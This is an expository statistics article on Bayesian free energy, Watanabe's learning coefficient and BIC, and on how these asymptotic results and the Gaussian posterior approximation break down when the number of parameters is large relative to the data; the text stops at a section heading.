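# Bayesian free energy when a model has more parameters than data points

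## Watanabe's free energy formula and why it assumes a fixed number of parameters

Bayesian statistics compares models by their evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives the observed data after averaging over its parameters. The free energy is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a model that predicted the data well has a low free energy. In 1978 Gideon Schwarz showed that the free energy of a well-behaved model with d parameters and n data points is about (d/2) log n plus the misfit at the best-fitting parameters. In work that began in 1999, Sumio Watanabe extended this result to models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter values give the same predictions. His formula replaces d/2 with a number λ, called the learning coefficient. Both proofs assume that the model, including its number of parameters, stays fixed as n grows. Large neural networks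 often have at least as many parameters as data points, and the proofs do not cover that case.

### Evidence, free energy and the complexity term

Suppose the data X_1, …, X_n are independent draws from a true distribution q. A model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w, which is a list of d real numbers. The likelihood of w is the product p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w). A prior φ(w) records how plausible each w was before the data came in. Multiplying likelihood by prior, and rescaling so that the total is one, yields the posterior. The rescaling constant is the evidence Z_n, and its negative logarithm is the free energy F_n:

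Z_n = ∫ p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw,  F_n = −log Z_n.

Some of this free energy is unavoidable. Write L_n(w) for the average of −log p(X_i|w) over the sample, and w_0 for the parameter whose expected loss under the true distribution is smallest. Even someone who knew w_0 in advance would incur nL_n(w_0). The rest is the complexity term, the price of not knowing the parameter in advance:

F_n − nL_n(w_0) = −log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw, where K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w_0).

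This identity holds for every n and d. The average of K_n(w) over samples is the population loss K(w), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution q to the model at w. The divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities, and it is zero only when they agree. If no parameter reproduces q exactly, Watanabe subtracts the smallest divergence the model can reach, so that K(w_0) is still 0.

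When K replaces K_n, parameters with K(w) below 1/n have a weight between 1/e and 1 in the integral, and parameters with K(w) far above 1/n have exponentially small weight. The complexity term is therefore roughly minus the log of the prior probability of the region K(w) ≤ 1/n, and its growth with n depends on how fast that probability shrinks.

### The regular case and BIC

In a regular model, different parameters give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix I(w_0), which is the matrix of second derivatives of K at w_0 when the model contains the truth, has no zero eigenvalue. Near w_0 the population loss is then approximately quadratic, K(w) ≈ ½(w − w_0)ᵀ I(w_0) (w − w_0). The region K(w) ≤ 1/n is roughly an ellipsoid with radii of order n^(−1/2), so in d dimensions its volume is of order n^(−d/2), and minus the log of the volume is (d/2) log n. Levine (2026), in *Math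 for AI Safety*, evaluates the full Gaussian integral and gets a volume factor of (2π/n)^(d/2) det I(w_0)^(−1/2). The only term in its negative logarithm that depends on n is (d/2) log n. A quadratic expansion followed by a Gaussian integral is called the Laplace approximation.

The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, follows in two moves. Nobody knows w_0, so put in its place the parameter ŵ that fits the sample best. Then drop everything that stays bounded as n grows. What remains is

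BIC = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n,

though many statisticians quote twice this number. It needs only the best fit and a count of parameters. With a million data points log n is about 13.8, so an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 6.9 to earn its place.

Both steps discard quantities that depend on d. Levine gives the limit of the remainder in the regular case, measured from the loss at w_0, as C − ½χ²_d. C is a constant for the model, and χ²_d is a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, the sum of the squares of d independent standard Gaussians. The random part has mean −d/2 and standard deviation √(d/2), which are both small in magnitude for a model with five parameters.

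### Volume near a singularity

A quadratic approximation to the loss can fail even for a network with a single hidden unit. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, discuss an example of Watanabe's in which the model's output is a·tanh(bx) plus noise and the true output is zero. The model is correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameters form two crossing lines. After a change of variable, the population loss K is a²b², and all its second derivatives are zero where the lines cross. A model is singular when different parameters give the same distribution or the Fisher matrix is degenerate, and this model meets both conditions.

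The volume argument survives if one stops assuming a ball. Let v(ε) be the prior probability of the set K(w) ≤ ε. For analytic K and a smooth positive prior, as ε goes to zero,

v(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. Its multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d.

If K = w² and w is uniform on [−1, 1], the set K ≤ ε is an interval of length 2√ε, so v(ε) = √ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. This λ is the regular value d/2 for d = 1. If instead K = a²b² and (a, b) is uniform on the square [−1, 1]², the set contains the points with |ab| ≤ √ε, and integration gives v(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε). Then λ is again 1/2, but m = 2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the set covers about 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% for the regular loss a² + b².

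Bhattacharya and colleagues use only elementary probability to explain where the logarithm comes from. Under a uniform prior on [0, 1]², −log(a²b²) is the sum of two independent exponential variables with rate 1/2, which has a Gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1/2. More generally, when K is a product of powers whose exponents are all equal, −log K has a Gamma distribution with shape m and rate λ. They use this to prove upper and lower bounds on ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw, both proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). For a²b², the integral is of order log n/√n. For a²b⁴, where b is the flatter direction, it is of order n^(−1/4), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

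In most models K is not already a product of powers, so Watanabe used the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, to put it in that form. For any analytic K there is a change of variables w = g(u), region by region, that turns K into a product u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). The same change turns the prior, times the Jacobian, into |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| times a positive function. Coordinate j then has the exponent (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest of these exponents over all coordinates and regions, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one region that share it. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a three-parameter network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Four regions suffice, and λ is 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2.

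### The theorem

Setting ε = 1/n in the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm suggests the result that Watanabe proved:

F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The O_p(1) term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows, and here it converges to a limiting distribution. In the regular case, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula has the same penalty as BIC. In a singular model with a positive prior, λ is at most d/2 and usually smaller, so BIC's penalty is too large by (d/2 − λ) log n to leading order, as *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) notes.

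The theorem requires a compact parameter set whose boundary is defined by analytic functions, and a prior that is the product of an analytic function and a smooth positive one. The log-ratio f(x, w) = log p(x|w_0)/p(x|w) must depend analytically on w so that Hironaka's theorem applies. All the best parameters must give the same distribution. The log-ratio must also have relatively finite variance, meaning that the mean of f² is at most a constant times K(w). This ensures that sampling noise in the loss vanishes as K does.

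The variance condition holds automatically if the model is regular or contains the true distribution. It can fail when a singular model does not contain the true distribution, and Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, warns that the free energy then behaves differently. A network fitted to real data could well be such a model, whatever its size.

None of these conditions involves the size of d. The parameter set is a subset of d-dimensional space, and d stays fixed as n goes to infinity. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) still gives the expansion in the same form, with the same O_p(1) term.

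### Prediction error as an increase in free energy

The free energy also determines how well the model predicts. After seeing n points, a Bayesian predicts the next one with the posterior average of p(x|w). By the definition of the posterior, the probability this gives to X_{n+1} is Z_{n+1}/Z_n. Its negative logarithm is F_{n+1} − F_n. Take expectations and subtract the entropy S of the true distribution, which is the loss that the truth itself would incur, and the result is

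E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n] − S,

where G_n is the generalization error, the divergence from the true distribution to the prediction. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, derives it in this form. The identity involves no limit and no condition on d.

Suppose the model contains the true distribution and the expected free energy is nS + λ log n plus smaller terms. Then its increase from n to n + 1, minus S, is about λ(log(n + 1) − log n), or roughly λ/n. The expansion alone doesn't prove this, because the remainder could tend to a constant and still change by more than 1/n from one n to the next. Watanabe therefore uses a separate argument about the posterior to prove E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n), where o(1/n) is an error that vanishes faster than 1/n.

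Summing the identity from zero data points to n shows that the expected complexity term equals the sum of the expected generalization errors at sample sizes 0, 1, …, n − 1. This holds for any number of parameters. If the complexity term is of order log n, the errors fall like 1/n, but if it is proportional to n, the average error over these sample sizes does not fall as n grows.

### Where the fixed dimension enters

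The proof starts by discarding the parameter values w with K(w) above some small ε. Watanabe's *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) gives a bound on the resulting error that contains the factor n^(d/2) exp(−nβε/4), where n is the number of data points, d is the number of parameters, and β is a constant that sets the sharpness of the posterior. As n grows, this factor vanishes if d is fixed but grows without bound if d = n. With β = 1, ε = 0.1 and a million data points, the factor is below one only if d is less than about 3,600. A more careful bound might do better, but this one does not cover a modern network.

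The proof then resolves the singularities on the remaining parameters and keeps only the leading term of the integral. Compactness guarantees that finitely many regions cover the parameter set, but it does not bound their number. The discarded terms are smaller by a factor of order 1/log n, multiplied by constants whose dependence on d Watanabe does not track and by an exponential of the squared maximum of the sampling noise over the parameter set. In a regular model, that squared maximum grows in proportion to d. Bhattacharya and colleagues, who treat products of powers without taking limits, find a relative correction of C(m)/log n, where m can be as large as d.

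Dropping the O_p(1) term from the formula can cause a large error even with ten parameters and a million data points. Suppose the parameters are uniform on [0, 1] and K = w_1² w_2² ⋯ w_10². All ten exponents tie, so λ = 1/2 and m = 10, and at n = 1,000,000 the formula without its remainder gives 6.9 − 23.6 = −16.7. With K in place of K_n, the true value cannot be negative, and it is at most 1.2 because 84% of the prior has K below one in a million. The dropped term is therefore about 17. It settles near 19 as n grows, and with d such factors instead of ten, this constant grows like d log d. More data helps only slowly. In the prior volume at ε = 1/n, the ratio of the next term to the leading one is 18/log n, which doesn't fall to a tenth until n reaches about 10^78.

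So neither the size of the remainder nor the n at which the formula becomes accurate has a stated bound in terms of d. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, likewise object that the O_p(1) term gives no control at a finite n and that the arguments do not directly apply when d is much larger than n. They instead give an upper bound on the posterior's average error that holds with a chosen probability. The bound contains λ log n and an explicit constant that does not depend on n.

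That constant still depends on the dimension. When the parameter is a d_1 × d_2 matrix, written as a product of two factors with inner dimension H, λ is at most H(d_1 + d_2)/2. The constant is of order H²(d_1 + d_2) times the logarithm of a quantity that includes the number of matrix entries. So λ log n dominates the constant only if n exceeds the number of entries raised to a power of order H. The bound may be loose, but as it stands it does not justify treating λ log n as the leading term for large models.

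Watanabe acknowledges that in deep learning even a huge sample is "far smaller than the infinity" that the theory requires. Physicists handle large systems by letting the number of components go to infinity, which is called the thermodynamic limit. He suspects that singular learning machines may not have such a limit, and leaves their large-scale behaviour as an open problem.

### What can happen when d grows

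A theorem that does not cover a case may still happen to be right there. One easy model shows both outcomes. Let each observation be a vector of d numbers, equal to an unknown vector w plus standard Gaussian noise. Give each coordinate of w an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1/d, which keeps the length of w near 1 however large d is, and draw the true w_0 from that prior. Every integral is Gaussian, and the expected complexity term is exactly

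(d/2) log(1 + n/d).

If d stays fixed while n grows, (d/2) log(1 + n/d) equals (d/2) log n − (d/2) log d plus a vanishing term. The theorem is therefore correct, with λ = d/2 and a bounded remainder that includes −(d/2) log d. But at n = d = 1,000, the exact value is 347, while (d/2) log n is 3,454. If the prior variance is 1 instead of 1/d, the same calculation gives (d/2) log(1 + n), and the leading term is accurate even at n = d. When d changes with n, the accuracy of the leading term therefore depends on how the prior changes too, an issue that does not arise when d is fixed.

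In the same model with prior variance 1/d, the posterior's total variance, summed over coordinates, is d/(n + d). When n is much larger than d, a typical draw from the posterior lies about √(d/n) from its centre, so the ball of radius n^(−1/2) had the right scale only because d was constant. The posterior shrinks to a point only if d/n → 0, a condition known as the concentration threshold. At n = d, the posterior still has half the prior's variance, and a quadratic expansion around a single best parameter is no longer justified in general, although it is exact for this Gaussian model.

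The four regimes below behave differently enough to need separate treatment. The sample ratio α = n/d is the number of data points per parameter.

| Regime | Complexity term in the Gaussian example, prior variance 1/d | Standing of λ log n |
|---|---|---|
| d fixed, n → ∞ (the fixed-dimension limit) | (d/2) log n + constant | Watanabe's theorem applies |
| d → ∞ with d/n → 0 | about (d/2) log(n/d) | no general theorem; the posterior can still concentrate |
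| d proportional to n (a proportional limit, α fixed) | (n/2α) log(1 + α) | the term is proportional to n, with no log n |
| d much larger than n | about n/2 | the term hardly depends on d |

In the last row, the complexity term rises by about half a unit per data point. Because this term is a sum of generalization errors, that increase is the error of a model that has learned almost nothing from the sample.

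The example is deliberately easy, since each observation carries information about every coordinate separately. In regression, an observation is a single number that mixes all the parameters, so the evidence depends on the eigenvalues of a random matrix. The natural measure of a neural network's size is its width, and a fully connected layer between two layers of width N has N² weights. A network whose width is proportional to n has a d of order n², which puts it in the last row of the table. A network with about as many weights as data points has a width of only about √n.

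## How the learning coefficient depends on the sample size

Watanabe's λ is an exponent in the limit ε → 0, which no finite dataset reaches. At a finite n, we can instead calculate how fast the complexity term is growing. This growth rate is usually close to λ at moderate n in a model with few parameters, but in a large model it can be thousands of times smaller than λ, as in a Gaussian example below with a million parameters and ten thousand observations.

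### A bound for every n and d

Networks of rectified linear units have kinks, which rule out the analytic methods behind Watanabe's theorem. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, therefore start from a bound that assumes very little:

E[F_n] ≤ nS − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

Here S is again the entropy of the true distribution q, and K(w) is the full Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if the model does not contain q.

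A short proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Let K_n(w) be the sample average of log q(X_i)/p(X_i|w), so that F_n = −Σ log q(X_i) − log ∫ exp(−nK_n) φ dw. Choose any probability density ρ(w) before seeing the data. Writing the integral as an average over ρ and applying Jensen's inequality gives

−log ∫ exp(−nK_n) φ dw ≤ n ∫ K_n ρ dw + ∫ ρ log(ρ/φ) dw.

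Averaging over samples turns K_n into K and the first part of F_n into nS. Since ρ was arbitrary, we can choose it proportional to exp(−nK)φ. The right-hand side then equals −log ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw, which proves the bound. The proof does not take a limit or restrict d.

The bound does not account for how the posterior adapts to the noise in the particular sample. *Predictability, complexity and learning* argues that the resulting error stays bounded as n grows if the model has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexibly it can fit arbitrary points. The error can still depend on d, and when n and d grow in proportion, it can be proportional to n.

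Even a model with one parameter can behave differently in small samples than in large ones. In an example from the same work, x lies between 0 and 2π, its density is proportional to exp(−sin(wx)), and the prior on w is uniform up to some large limit. In a small sample, some very high frequency w will put nearly every data point on a peak of the density and fit better than the true w. The complexity term eventually grows like ½ log n, but only once n is large enough relative to the width of the prior, and no single n is large enough for every width.

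### The slope at a finite sample size

The scale-dependent learning coefficient λ(n) is the slope of the expected complexity term against log n. If the model contains the truth, the expected complexity term is E[F_n] − nS, and so

λ(n) = d(E[F_n] − nS) / d log n.

One more observation raises the expected complexity term by E[G_n] and log n by about 1/n, so the slope λ(n) is approximately n E[G_n]. As n grows with d fixed, λ(n) tends to λ under Watanabe's conditions. In the earlier Gaussian example, with complexity term (d/2) log(1 + n/d), the slope is (d/2) · n/(n + d), which is half of λ = d/2 when n = d.

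The volume bound allows a geometric approximation to λ(n). As before, let v(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) ≤ ε. Integration by parts turns the integral in the bound into

∫ exp(−nK) φ dw = ∫ e^(−t) v(t/n) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

The factor e^(−t) suppresses large t, so the integral depends mainly on v(ε) for ε near 1/n. If v(ε) behaves there like a constant times ε^ℓ, the integral is proportional to n^(−ℓ), and its negative logarithm has slope ℓ against log n. The local exponent ℓ is the slope of log v against log ε. It only approximates λ(n), because an upper bound on a function does not bound its derivative.

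For K = a²b² with a uniform prior on the square, where λ = 1/2, the local exponent is ½ − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)). It is about 0.41 at ε = 10^(−4) and comes within 1% of λ only when 1/ε is about 10^86. *Intrinsic regularization effect in Bayesian nonlinear regression scaled by observed data* (2020) gives a similar expression for a related measure, λ − (m − 1)(1/log n + 1/log² n), where m is the multiplicity. So convergence to λ can be very slow even with two parameters, though the error here is modest.

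When the exponent is large, the scale that matters is ε ≈ λ(n)/n rather than 1/n, because the product e^(−t) v(t/n) peaks where t equals the local exponent. Coding theory suggests why the factor λ(n) appears. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes a code for regular models that rounds parameters to a grid of spacing about 1/√n. This rounding corresponds to a divergence of order 1/n for each coordinate, so if the data determine k coordinates, the total is about k/n.

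### A million parameters and ten thousand observations

As an example, suppose the population loss is K(w) = ½ Σ s_i w_i² with s_i = 1/i², every w_i has a standard Gaussian prior, and there are d = 10^6 parameters and n = 10^4 observations. In one model with this loss, each observation consists of d numbers, the i-th number is √s_i w_i plus standard Gaussian noise, and the true parameter is w = 0. This model is regular, so its learning coefficient is λ = d/2 = 500,000.

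The integral splits into d one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, each equal to (1 + n s_i)^(−1/2). The volume bound on the complexity term is therefore

½ Σ log(1 + n s_i).

Euler's product for the hyperbolic sine can be used to check the bound. The product of (1 + n/i²) over all i from 1 to infinity is sinh(π√n)/(π√n). At n = 10^4, half its logarithm is 157.1 − 3.2 = 153.9, and the terms beyond i = 10^6 account for only 0.005 of that. So the bound is about 154 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Its slope against log n is ½ Σ n s_i/(1 + n s_i), which is 78.3 at this n.

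The fixed-dimension formula looks very different. Its leading term, (d/2) log n, is 4.6 million. Its constant includes ½ Σ log s_i = −log(d!), which is −12.8 million. They add up to −8.2 million, an impossible value for a quantity that cannot be negative. Nothing is wrong with the algebra, because

log(1 + n s_i) = log n + log s_i + log(1 + 1/(n s_i))

holds for every i. The fixed-dimension expansion drops the last term, which is safe only if n s_i is large. Here n s_i is below 1 for every i above 100. For the last parameter, log n + log s_i is −18.4, whereas the true contribution log(1 + n s_i) is 0.00000001. Almost all the parameters are like this, and the terms that the expansion drops add up to 8.2 million.

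For the same reason, the leading term has no meaning on its own at this n. Counting the data in thousands instead of units would move 3.5 million nats from the leading term to the constant without changing the model or the data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the curvature constant in the volume formula as "less significant than the scaling exponent". That is right as ε → 0, but in this example the constant is nearly three times as large as the leading term.

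Replacing the sum with an integral gives a slope of approximately ½√n · arctan(d/√n). When n is far below d², the arctangent is close to π/2, so the slope is about 0.79√n regardless of d. The slope reaches 79% of its limit, d/2, at n = d² and 99% at about n = 33d².

| n | Volume bound (nats) | Its slope | Slope as a share of d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 154 | 78 | 0.016% |
| 10^6 | 1,566 | 785 | 0.16% |
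| 10^8 | 15,652 | 7,804 | 1.6% |
| 10^10 | 152,000 | 73,600 | 15% |
| 10^12 | 1.13 million | 393,000 | 79% |
| 10^14 | 3.30 million | 498,000 | 99.7% |

Even at n = 10^14, where the slope has nearly converged, (d/2) log n is 16.1 million but the bound is 3.3 million. The constant is more than a tenth of the leading term until n reaches about 10^111.

Here too, the slope of log v against log ε depends on the choice of ε. It is 78, the correct value, at ε = λ(n)/n = 0.0078, but would be about 6,100 at ε = 1/n.

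Since everything is Gaussian, one can also compute the expected complexity term exactly. If the true parameter is w = 0, the term is 76 nats and its slope is 39. If the true parameter is drawn at random from the prior, these values are 154 and 78, and the volume bound rises to 232 on average. In both cases the bound is too high by ½ Σ n s_i/(1 + n s_i), or 78 nats. At fixed d this gap tends to d/2 as n grows, so it doesn't affect the limiting slope, but at n = 10^4 the gap is as large as the complexity term for w = 0.

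### Four measures of dimension

"Effective dimension" refers to several quantities that agree, up to a factor of two, only in special cases. MacKay's effective dimension is Σ s_i/(s_i + c), where the s_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and c > 0 is a cut-off. Eigenvalues far above c each add about 1 to the sum, and those far below c each add almost nothing. The rank of the Hessian counts every nonzero eigenvalue equally, however small.

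In the example with a million parameters, MacKay's sum with c = 1/n is exactly twice the slope of the volume bound because K is quadratic and the prior is a standard Gaussian. Without those assumptions, the two can be completely different. For K = a²b², the Hessian is zero at the point where the two lines of best parameters cross, so MacKay's sum is zero there even though the complexity term grows with n.

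| Quantity | What determines it | Million-parameter example, n = 10^4 | K = a²b², n = 10^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | prior volume as ε → 0 | 500,000 | 1/2 |
| λ(n), as approximated by the volume bound | prior volume at ε near λ(n)/n | 78 | 0.41 |
| MacKay's effective dimension, c = 1/n | sizes of the Hessian eigenvalues at one parameter | 157 | 0 at the crossing |
| Rank of the Hessian | number of nonzero eigenvalues at one parameter | 1,000,000 | 0 at the crossing |

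In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) show that, of these quantities, MacKay's sum is at most the rank, which is at most twice the local learning coefficient. These bounds can be very loose. Here the three values are 157, 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, and neither of the larger ones is useful for estimating the complexity penalty at 10,000 observations. The estimate λ̂, which comes from sampling near a trained parameter, also depends on n and need not equal any of the four quantities.

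The learning capacity is easy to mistake for λ(n). LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treat n as an inverse temperature and define the learning capacity by analogy with heat capacity. It measures how fast the expected prediction loss falls as n grows, and in the notation used here it equals λ(n) − dλ(n)/d log n. At fixed d, both quantities normally tend to λ as n grows, but at finite n they can differ by a factor of two. In the million-parameter example with the truth drawn from the prior, the learning capacity is 39 and λ(n) is 78.

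LaMont and Wiggins also explain why most of the parameters add so little to the learning capacity. Each direction has a critical sample size, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. In this example it is 1/s_i = i². Below this size, the prior determines the parameter and the direction adds almost nothing. Far above it, the direction adds ½. At n = 10^4, the boundary between these two groups of directions is at i = 100.

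Singularities reduce the learning capacity in a different way. LaMont and Wiggins computed it for a mixture of two exponential lifetimes, which has three free parameters, with 100 observations. The learning capacity was 1.5, half the number of parameters, when the true distribution contained both components in equal amounts, and 0.61 when it contained only one.

In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) estimated the same quantity for neural networks by training 100 networks at each of roughly 15 sample sizes and differentiating the average test loss. A small network for handwritten digits had 78,902 weights and a learning capacity of 609, with an uncertainty of 560. A recurrent language network with 13.5 million weights had a capacity of about 5,800, or 0.04% of its weights. These are properties of networks trained by gradient descent, not of exact posteriors. The capacities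 appeared to level off at large n, but the main estimates came from fitting a sigmoid curve, which levels off by construction and so weakens this evidence. Chen and colleagues report similar estimates from polynomial fits.

### Power-law spectra

Nothing in the argument depends on the exponent 2. Let s_i = i^(−a) with a > 1, and keep n large but well below d^a. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

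½ Σ log(1 + n s_i) ≈ [π / (2 sin(π/a))] · n^(1/a).

The bound grows as a power of n. Its slope with respect to log n is 1/a times the bound, so the slope grows too. Neither depends on the number of parameters, d. At n = 10^4, a = 2 gives the 154 nats found above. If a = 4, the eigenvalues fall faster and the exact sum is 18 nats. As a approaches 1, the growth becomes nearly proportional to n. For a below 1, the sum of the eigenvalues increases without limit as d grows, so d matters again.

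If the truth is drawn from the prior, as in the exact calculation above, the expected generalization error is λ(n)/n, which falls like n^(1/a − 1). For a = 2, it falls like 1/√n. The usual 1/n rate holds once n is far above d^a.

*Predictability, complexity and learning* derives the same growth law from the prior volume. If the density of models at divergence D from the truth vanishes like exp(−B/D^μ), the complexity term grows like n^(μ/(μ+1)). A spectrum with exponent a corresponds to μ = 1/(a − 1), which gives n^(1/a). For a = 2, the constant B is π²/16, and the paper's formula reproduces the leading term (π/2)√n. With infinitely many parameters, this density vanishes faster than any power of D, so no finite λ exists, although λ(n) is finite at every n.

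### The prior-mass condition

Nonparametric statistics deals with models that have infinitely many parameters, so its theorems cannot rely on a finite λ. They use a rate r_n, the distance from the truth within which the posterior should eventually lie. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart (2000), in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, require the prior to put enough probability near the truth:

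prior probability of {K(w) ≤ r_n², mean squared log-ratio ≤ r_n²} ≥ exp(−C n r_n²),

where C is a constant and the log-ratio compares the true density with the model's. Apart from the second requirement inside the braces, this is the statement −log v(r_n²) ≤ C n r_n². With C = 1, the smallest r_n² that satisfies it in the million-parameter example is about 0.0078. This is the ε at which the slope of the log volume matched λ(n), and there both sides of the inequality are about 78.

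The integral of exp(−nK)φ is at least exp(−n r_n²) v(r_n²), so the condition on prior mass bounds the expected complexity term of the free energy by (1 + C) n r_n². Ghosal and colleagues prove a version that holds with high probability instead of on average. The expected complexity term is the sum of the generalization errors at sample sizes 0 to n − 1, so the condition on prior mass is enough by itself to guarantee that the average of these errors is at most (1 + C) r_n².

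In a model with fixed d, the condition gives r_n² of order λ (log n)/n, but the error at sample size n is only λ/n. The extra logarithm arises partly because the bound controls an average over all earlier sample sizes, when the errors were larger. Ghosal and colleagues point out that the logarithm is unnecessary and give a more refined theorem that removes it. With a power-law spectrum, the average and the final error are of the same order, so no logarithm appears.

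Prior mass does not guarantee that the posterior concentrates near the truth. For that, Ghosal and colleagues also limit the size of the model: apart from a set with very small prior probability, it may contain at most exp(n r_n²) distributions that are pairwise at least r_n apart. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, discuss a counterexample by Barron, Schervish and Wasserman that shows why some such limit is necessary. The prior there gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet the posterior tends to put all its mass on distributions at a Hellinger distance of about 0.77 from it. (Hellinger distance compares the square roots of two densities and cannot exceed 1.41.)

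This is consistent with the bound on prediction error. A Bayesian predicts with the average of the distributions in the posterior, and that average can be close to the truth even when each distribution is far from it. The free energy can therefore be low even when almost every individual parameter in the posterior is wrong.

Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang prove that prior mass is enough to bound the error if one raises the likelihood to a fixed power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. The bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − power), which diverges as the power approaches 1. The result does not carry over to the ordinary posterior, where the power is 1. *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) likewise concludes from the counterexample that the prior needs further regularity when the power is near 1.

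The prior-mass condition also gives only an upper bound on the complexity term, so it cannot determine λ(n). The theorem of Ghosal and colleagues further requires r_n → 0. If the complexity term is proportional to n, as in the first Gaussian example with d proportional to n, no r_n that tends to 0 can satisfy the condition.

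## When the posterior stays Gaussian as the number of parameters grows

Prior mass near the truth bounds the complexity term but doesn't determine the posterior's shape. The (d/2) log n penalty comes from a Gaussian posterior whose width shrinks like 1/√n in every direction. For regular models with a fixed number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees this shape. If d grows with n, the guarantee holds only when d grows slowly. In many models n has to be much larger than d², and in some much larger than d³.

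### The theorem for fixed d

The theorem compares the posterior with a Gaussian centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ, with covariance (n I(w_0))⁻¹, where n is the number of data points, I is the Fisher information matrix and w_0 is the true parameter. If the model is regular and contains the truth, and the prior density is continuous and positive near w_0, the total variation distance between the posterior and this Gaussian tends to zero in probability as n grows. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, so at a distance of 0.05 the Gaussian gives every event a probability within five percentage points of its posterior probability.

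In repeated samples, ŵ scatters around w_0 with the same covariance as the posterior. A region that holds 95% of the posterior (a credible set) therefore also covers the true parameter in about 95% of samples.

The theorem is also relevant to the BIC penalty, (d/2) log n, which is part of the log of the Gaussian's peak density. At any parameter value, the evidence equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by the posterior density. Two distributions that are close in total variation give similar probabilities to every set, but their densities can still differ at a single point, so the error in the evidence needs a separate analysis.

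### How the condition reached d³/n

Spokoiny (2018), in *Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension*, credits Subhashis Ghosal with early conditions on how fast the number of parameters d can grow with the number of observations n while the posterior stays approximately Gaussian. Ghosal's 1999 theorem for linear regression requires d⁴ log d / n → 0, and the 2000 theorem for exponential families, which include the Poisson and multinomial models, requires d³ log d / n → 0. Spokoiny's theorem for smooth models of independent observations requires d³/n → 0, gives error bounds at finite n, and allows the model to be wrong.

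The exponent 3 comes from a short calculation. If the parameters are rescaled so that the limiting Gaussian has variance 1 in every direction, a typical posterior draw lies about √d from the centre. At that distance, the curvature of the log-likelihood has changed by a relative amount of order √(d/n). Multiplying this change by the distance gives the error in the gradient, d/√n, and multiplying by the distance again gives the error in the log-likelihood, √(d³/n).

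Spokoiny finds three thresholds for a model with d parameters and n observations. The maximum-likelihood estimate is consistent if d/n → 0, its usual linear expansion holds if d²/n → 0, and the Gaussian approximation to the posterior holds if d³/n → 0. With a million observations, d has to be well below 1,000,000 for the first, 1,000 for the second and 100 for the third. Credible sets built from the posterior's covariance matrix can need even more data. Spokoiny's bounds for them require d⁴/n to be small, because small errors in d directions add up.

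### A Poisson model that fails near d = n^(1/3)

*Finite Sample Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems* (Panov and Spokoiny, 2014) shows that no condition weaker than d³/n → 0 guarantees an approximately Gaussian posterior for all smooth models. Its example splits n Poisson counts into d equal groups. Each group has its own unknown rate, and every true rate is 1/d. The quantity of interest is the average of the d log-rates. The rates have independent exponential priors, so their posteriors are Gamma distributions.

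Suppose a group records m events. The posterior mean of its log-rate exceeds the maximum-likelihood estimate by about 1/(2m), and the posterior standard deviation is about 1/√m. For one group, this shift hardly matters. Averaging over d groups divides the standard deviation by √d but leaves the shift unchanged, because every group shifts the same way. Here m is about n/d², so the posterior of the average sits about ½√(d³/n) standard deviations from the center given by the theorem. With a million observations and 100 groups, each group has about 100 events, so the shift is about 0.05 standard deviations for each log-rate and 0.5 for their average.

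The shift never goes away if d³/n stays constant, and it grows without limit if d³/n does. Panov and Spokoiny prove the second case for d below the order of n^(3/8).

The effect on credible intervals depends on the prior. The maximum-likelihood estimate of each log-rate is too low by about 1/(2m) on average. Under the exponential prior, the posterior's shift happens to correct this, so the intervals are accurate even though the theorem fails. A prior that is flat in the log-rates shifts the posterior by the same amount in the other direction. With 100 groups, the posterior for the average log-rate is then centered one standard deviation too low, and its nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 83% of the time.

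### Why d² is often enough

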